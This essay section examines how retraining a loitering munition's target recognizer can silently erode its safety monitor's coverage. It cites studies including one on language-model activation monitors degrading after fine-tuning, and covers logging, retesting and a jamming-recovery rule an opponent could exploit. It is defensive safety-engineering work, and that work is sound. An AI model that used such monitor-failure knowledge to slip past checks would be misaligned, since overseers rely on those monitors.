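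Coverage is the share of the recognizer's errors that the monitor catches, so it can change whenever those errors change. Popov and Strigini (2010) argue in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* that a checker's coverage cannot be defined without assuming a component for it to check. In principle, a change to that component or its surroundings can move coverage to any value from 0 to 100%.

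The table shows two possible updates to the munition's recognizer. The monitor still misses 3% of errors in ordinary encounters and 90% in snow, and snow still makes up 2% of encounters.

| Recognizer | Errs in ordinary encounters | Errs in snow | Errs overall | Coverage | False engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 0.2% | 40% | 1 in 100 | 27% | 1 in 138 |
| **Update A** | 0.05% | 40% | 1 in 118 | 15% | 1 in 139 |
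| **Update B** | 0.05% | 45% | 1 in 105 | 14% | 1 in 123 |

Update A removes 15% of the recognizer's errors, but the monitor was already blocking nearly all of those, so the munition hardly improves. An engineer who combined the new error rate with the monitor's old coverage would predict one false engagement in 161 encounters. With update B, the recognizer still makes fewer errors than the original, but the munition makes 12% more false engagements.

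Popov and Strigini identify only one kind of component improvement that is guaranteed to help the whole system. The component must become correct on some inputs where it used to fail, without failing on any input it used to get right. Retraining a neural network does not guarantee this kind of improvement. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a camera-based aircraft controller that engineers retrained on its known failures. The retrained controller did better than the original in some situations but worse in others.

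Updates to commercial products show a similar pattern. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared successive versions of AI services from several companies. On one test set, 65% of the errors that Amazon's service fixed in a year were on inputs that both rival services already got right, though only 34% of its earlier errors were on such inputs. The update also fixed 78 errors that all three services had shared, and created 78 new ones. If a rival service had been Amazon's monitor, the update would mostly have removed errors that the monitor could already catch.

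### A safer driver in a less safe car

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a simulated car. A neural network learned to drive the car through a virtual town. The monitor had no learned part. It tracked objects ahead and estimated their relative speed using lidar, which the network did not use. It braked if the car came too close to an object to stop safely.

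The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training and tested each version in the same 2,400 scenarios. These combined 150 trips with four levels of traffic and four random variations. They measured coverage like this:

1. Drive without the monitor until the car crashes or arrives, and record every action.
2. Replay the trip and record the monitor's alerts, but keep the brakes disconnected from it.
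3. Connect the brakes for the last two seconds before the recorded crash.
4. Count the crash as prevented if the car avoids the collision.

Without the replay, an early false alarm might have slowed the car enough that it never encountered the hazard. These results are from the easiest traffic.

| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
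| **1** | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| **2** | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| **3** | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| **4** | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| **5** | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the network alone became much safer, but the monitored car crashed slightly more often. Its crash rate, averaged over the four traffic levels, rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. If coverage had stayed at its stage 2 level, the rate would have been 0.107, so reusing the stage 2 coverage figure would have underestimated crashes by 39%. The worst case was traffic with twice as many vehicles, where the network alone crashed 26% less often but the monitored car crashed 18% more often. The network had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to prevent a crash, and a larger share of the situations it still could not handle were also too hard for the monitor.

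This happened even though the monitor had its own sensor and no training data. So even a weapon designer who has carefully isolated the monitor has to measure its coverage again after retraining the recognizer.

The published figures also suggest how a team could overlook the problem. With the monitor active, stage 5 was safer than stage 4 at every traffic level. A team that compared each version only with the previous one would have approved stage 5, even though stage 2 was safer than both. Each new version should be compared with the best earlier version.

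Terrosi and colleagues think their experiment proves that the effect can happen, but not how common it is in real systems. Their car was immature and crashed far more often than any real product could, and in their set-up the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one. They want others to repeat the training many times to find out how likely each trend is. However, coverage dropped between stages 2 and 5 at all four traffic levels, so the drop is unlikely to be a fluke of the scenarios.

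### Later evidence from other networks

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The closest evidence from image recognition is *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), which tested 21 out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods on 56 versions of one image classifier. The versions shared an architecture and training images but were trained by different methods. On average, detection improved as the classifier's accuracy rose to the standard version's 76%, then declined slightly as accuracy rose further. The particular pairing of classifier and detector explained 21% of the variation in scores, far more than the choice of either one alone.

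An earlier study, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021), found that two monitors performed better when the networks they checked were better trained. The two findings are compatible if the networks in the 2021 study were still in the range where accuracy and detection rise together.

Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors that stay fairly steady when the training method changes, such as GRAM, which uses statistics from many of the network's layers. But a monitor that stays steady through updates can still be useless against ordinary errors. On familiar images, GRAM was no better than guessing at telling the classifier's wrong labels from its right ones.

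Monitors that use the recognizer's internal features may also stop working well after retraining, because it can change what those features mean. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained small monitors on the internal numbers of two language models, froze the monitors, updated the models and tested the monitors again. After fine-tuning (further training on new examples), AUROC fell by at least 0.05, which Duan counted as a large drop, in 43% to 54% of cases. After quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save computing), it fell that much in only about 1% to 3% of cases.

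Most of the lost information was still in the updated models but had moved. Duan ran the same unlabelled inputs through the old and new versions and calculated how to convert the new numbers back into the old ones, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The same repair might work for the munition's monitor, because it compares features with stored averages. But it would also restore the monitor's old blind spot, and the monitor might not catch the recognizer's new errors. Duan's percentages come from text, so they don't predict how often a thermal monitor would fail. His warning that nobody will notice this kind of failure without measuring again still applies to the munition.

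### How maintenance makes the components more alike

Suppose a winter campaign produces 50,000 thermal frames, and the recognizer and monitor teams both retrain their models on them. If all the frames come from a valley where farmers haul hay and nobody hauls timber, the two models will share a new blind spot for vehicles carrying timber.

The labels are a bigger worry, because the quickest way to label field images is to accept the weapon's output. If the recognizer classified a timber truck as a launcher and the monitor let it through, the truck would enter both collections as a launcher. The next versions of both components would then learn the mistake, as with the mislabelled cranes.

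Each of the monitor's alerts marks a possible error that could be used to train the recognizer, but this training might reduce coverage even further. Terrosi and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. In 100,000 encounters with non-targets, the original recognizer makes about 996 errors, of which the monitor blocks 270 and misses 726. If retraining removed exactly those 270, the recognizer would make 27% fewer errors, but coverage would fall to zero and the munition would still make one false engagement in 138 encounters. That rate is the same as before retraining, but anyone who still assumed 27% coverage would wrongly promise one in 189. The team should keep some alerts out of training for later tests, and put at least as much effort into finding errors that caused no alert.

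Retuning both thresholds on one dataset can make the recognizer and the monitor more permissive on the same inputs. In the earlier example, the monitor blocked a real launcher in snow at a feature distance of 3.5 and a heated greenhouse at 4.6. If operators complain about the launcher and engineers raise the threshold from 3 to 5, the monitor will permit attacks on both. On a dataset with many launchers and no greenhouses, this change would look like an improvement with no drawback. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that raising alarm thresholds merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety.

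One defence is to divide field recordings by place and date before either team receives them, with separate shares for the recognizer, the monitor and the testers. The drawback is that each team gets fewer winter images, which matters when they are scarce. Suppose that sharing them between the recognizer and monitor teams cut the recognizer's errors in snow from 40% to 2%, but the monitor then missed all the remaining errors. The munition would make one false engagement in about 2,200 encounters, which is far better than one in 138. Sharing is the right choice in that case, as long as nobody assumes the monitor catches any errors in snow until someone has measured it. The testers' share should stay separate either way.

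### Why use in the field reveals few shared blind spots

Field use mainly reveals the errors that the monitor catches. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) points out that deployed image classifiers accept confident predictions automatically, so confident errors go unnoticed. In the munition's log, the 726 missed errors look like valid attacks.

Finding out what a vehicle really was is also harder after a strike than after a block. An operator can look again at a vehicle that was not struck, but a struck one may be a burnt wreck behind enemy lines, and the camera that filmed it no longer exists. If reviewers confirmed all 270 blocked errors but only 5% of the 726 missed ones, the records would contain 270 blocks and about 36 misses. Coverage calculated from those records would be 88%, while the real figure is 27%.

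The Patriot shootdowns became known because they killed allied aircrew, but the death of a truck driver on the other side of the front may not lead to any inquiry.

A drop in alerts is just as hard to interpret. The recognizer may have improved, there may be fewer unfamiliar vehicles around, or an update may have left the monitor out of date.

An army can get better evidence by having reviewers check a random sample of permitted engagements and identify each vehicle from a source other than the munition's camera. In winter, it can also fly unarmed munitions over its own roads, where people on the ground can identify every vehicle. These flights would reveal the timber truck problem without killing anyone.

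### What to log and when to retest

For each encounter, a useful log would contain:

- the raw frames from every sensor, before any preprocessing
- the recognizer's scores for all classes, and the monitor's measurement, threshold and decision, including when it permits the attack
- the versions of both components and of the sensor software
- the temperature, ground cover, distance and estimated navigation error
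- what the operator did, and when
- what the vehicle turned out to be, and how anyone knows

The raw frames are the most important part of the log because engineers can replay them through the next version. The log should include frames of some vehicles that the recognizer correctly labelled as non-targets, since a retrained recognizer may get those wrong. A munition destroys its own memory on impact and jamming can cut its datalink, so the most complete records will probably come from unarmed flights.

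These changes should trigger a joint retest:

| Change | What may go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognizer retrained or fine-tuned** | Different errors remain, and its features change meaning | Full joint test |
| **Recognizer quantized** | Usually little, but some monitors get much worse | Short joint test, then the full one if results differ |
| **Monitor refitted or its threshold changed** | Different errors get through | Full joint test, including valid targets |
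| **New camera, lens or preprocessing** | The input to both components changes at once | Full joint test |
| **Heavier warhead or new flight controls** | A veto comes too late to stop the dive | Timing and recovery tests |
| **New region, season or list of targets** | The mix of errors changes, although the software doesn't | Joint test in the new conditions |

A change to the warhead is easy to overlook because the warhead plays no part in recognition. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) reports simulations in which a safety monitor kept its old settings after the vehicle had changed. Collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy, and updating the settings eliminated them. *Who Improves the Robot?* likewise calls for joint checks when the main controller, its monitor or its backup changes. These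 checks cover detection errors, response delays and the ability to recover.

In a joint retest, testers run the old and new recognizer-monitor pairs on the same withheld encounters and list every error that has appeared or disappeared. If an update fixes 40 recognizer errors that the monitor used to block and creates 10 that it misses, the update adds 10 false engagements even though the recognizer makes 30 fewer errors.

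Terrosi and colleagues admit that assessing the whole system after every change takes much more work than assessing each part separately. An army at war may not want to wait for the results. It can keep using the last recognizer and monitor that passed together, or field the new recognizer and assume that the monitor catches nothing. The second choice makes sense only if the new recognizer's error rate is acceptable without the monitor.

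### Regaining permission to engage

Jamming or smoke can also make test evidence inapplicable within seconds by taking the weapon outside the conditions it was validated for. A designer has to decide when the weapon may treat those conditions as restored.

In August 2026 the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, published a proposal by Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher. He describes a loitering munition that loses its datalink and reliable satellite navigation while smoke or decoys degrade its sensor picture. It correctly gives up its permission to engage. Then one clean position update arrives, or a target track holds steady for a few seconds. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, either one alone can restore full permission.

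Oktenli wants weapons to lose permission immediately and regain it slowly. His process has four parts:

1. Define in advance what must be true for each action, such as navigating, tracking or attacking.
2. Withdraw permission as soon as a mandatory condition fails, and restore it only on evidence that persists.
3. Tie the restored permission to the evidence behind it, so that it lapses if the sensor frame, the target track or the model version changes before the attack.
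4. Have red teams attack the recovery rule itself, for example with pulsed interference.

Depending on the mission, the weapon might also need independent corroboration or fresh input from an operator. Oktenli sets no standard waiting time because a defence against a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition near civilians. Oktenli argues for the design but reports no trial of it, so the article is not evidence that it works.

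Requiring evidence to persist over several readings protects against random interference, but does little against an opponent who controls the interference. If random interference leaves one reading in five clean, the chance of ten clean readings in a row is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in 10 million. But an opponent can supply all ten by switching the jammer off for a moment. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) makes a similar distinction for computer-controlled radio networks. According to that paper, existing guarantees for runtime monitors assume that measurement errors are either zero or random, and an attacker's interference is neither. Protection against an opponent therefore requires corroboration from a source that they can't easily control at the same time.

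Corroborating evidence also has to be relevant to the question being decided. A clean satellite signal and a steady thermal track may show that the jamming has stopped, but they don't show whether the bars on a truck are logs. The proposal by itself would not have protected the timber truck's driver either. The camera, the datalink and the navigation all work normally in snow, so the munition never loses permission.

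One objection is that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously and create an area where the weapon can't attack. Oktenli replies that the enemy is already attacking sensors and navigation, and that leaving the weapon with full permission to attack when its evidence is degraded "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would let the weapon keep navigating, tracking and relaying data, and let it attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors still agreed.

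This reply is convincing about why the munition should stop, but the sanctuary remains. A commander may lose real targets to a cheap jammer, and those losses should be counted as false inhibitions. The sanctuary's size depends partly on the munition's sensors. If a munition needs satellite navigation to confirm that it is inside its approved area, jamming that one signal will stop it. A munition that can also fix its position from landscape features is harder to stop, and its designers can give it more freedom under jamming without lowering the standard of evidence.
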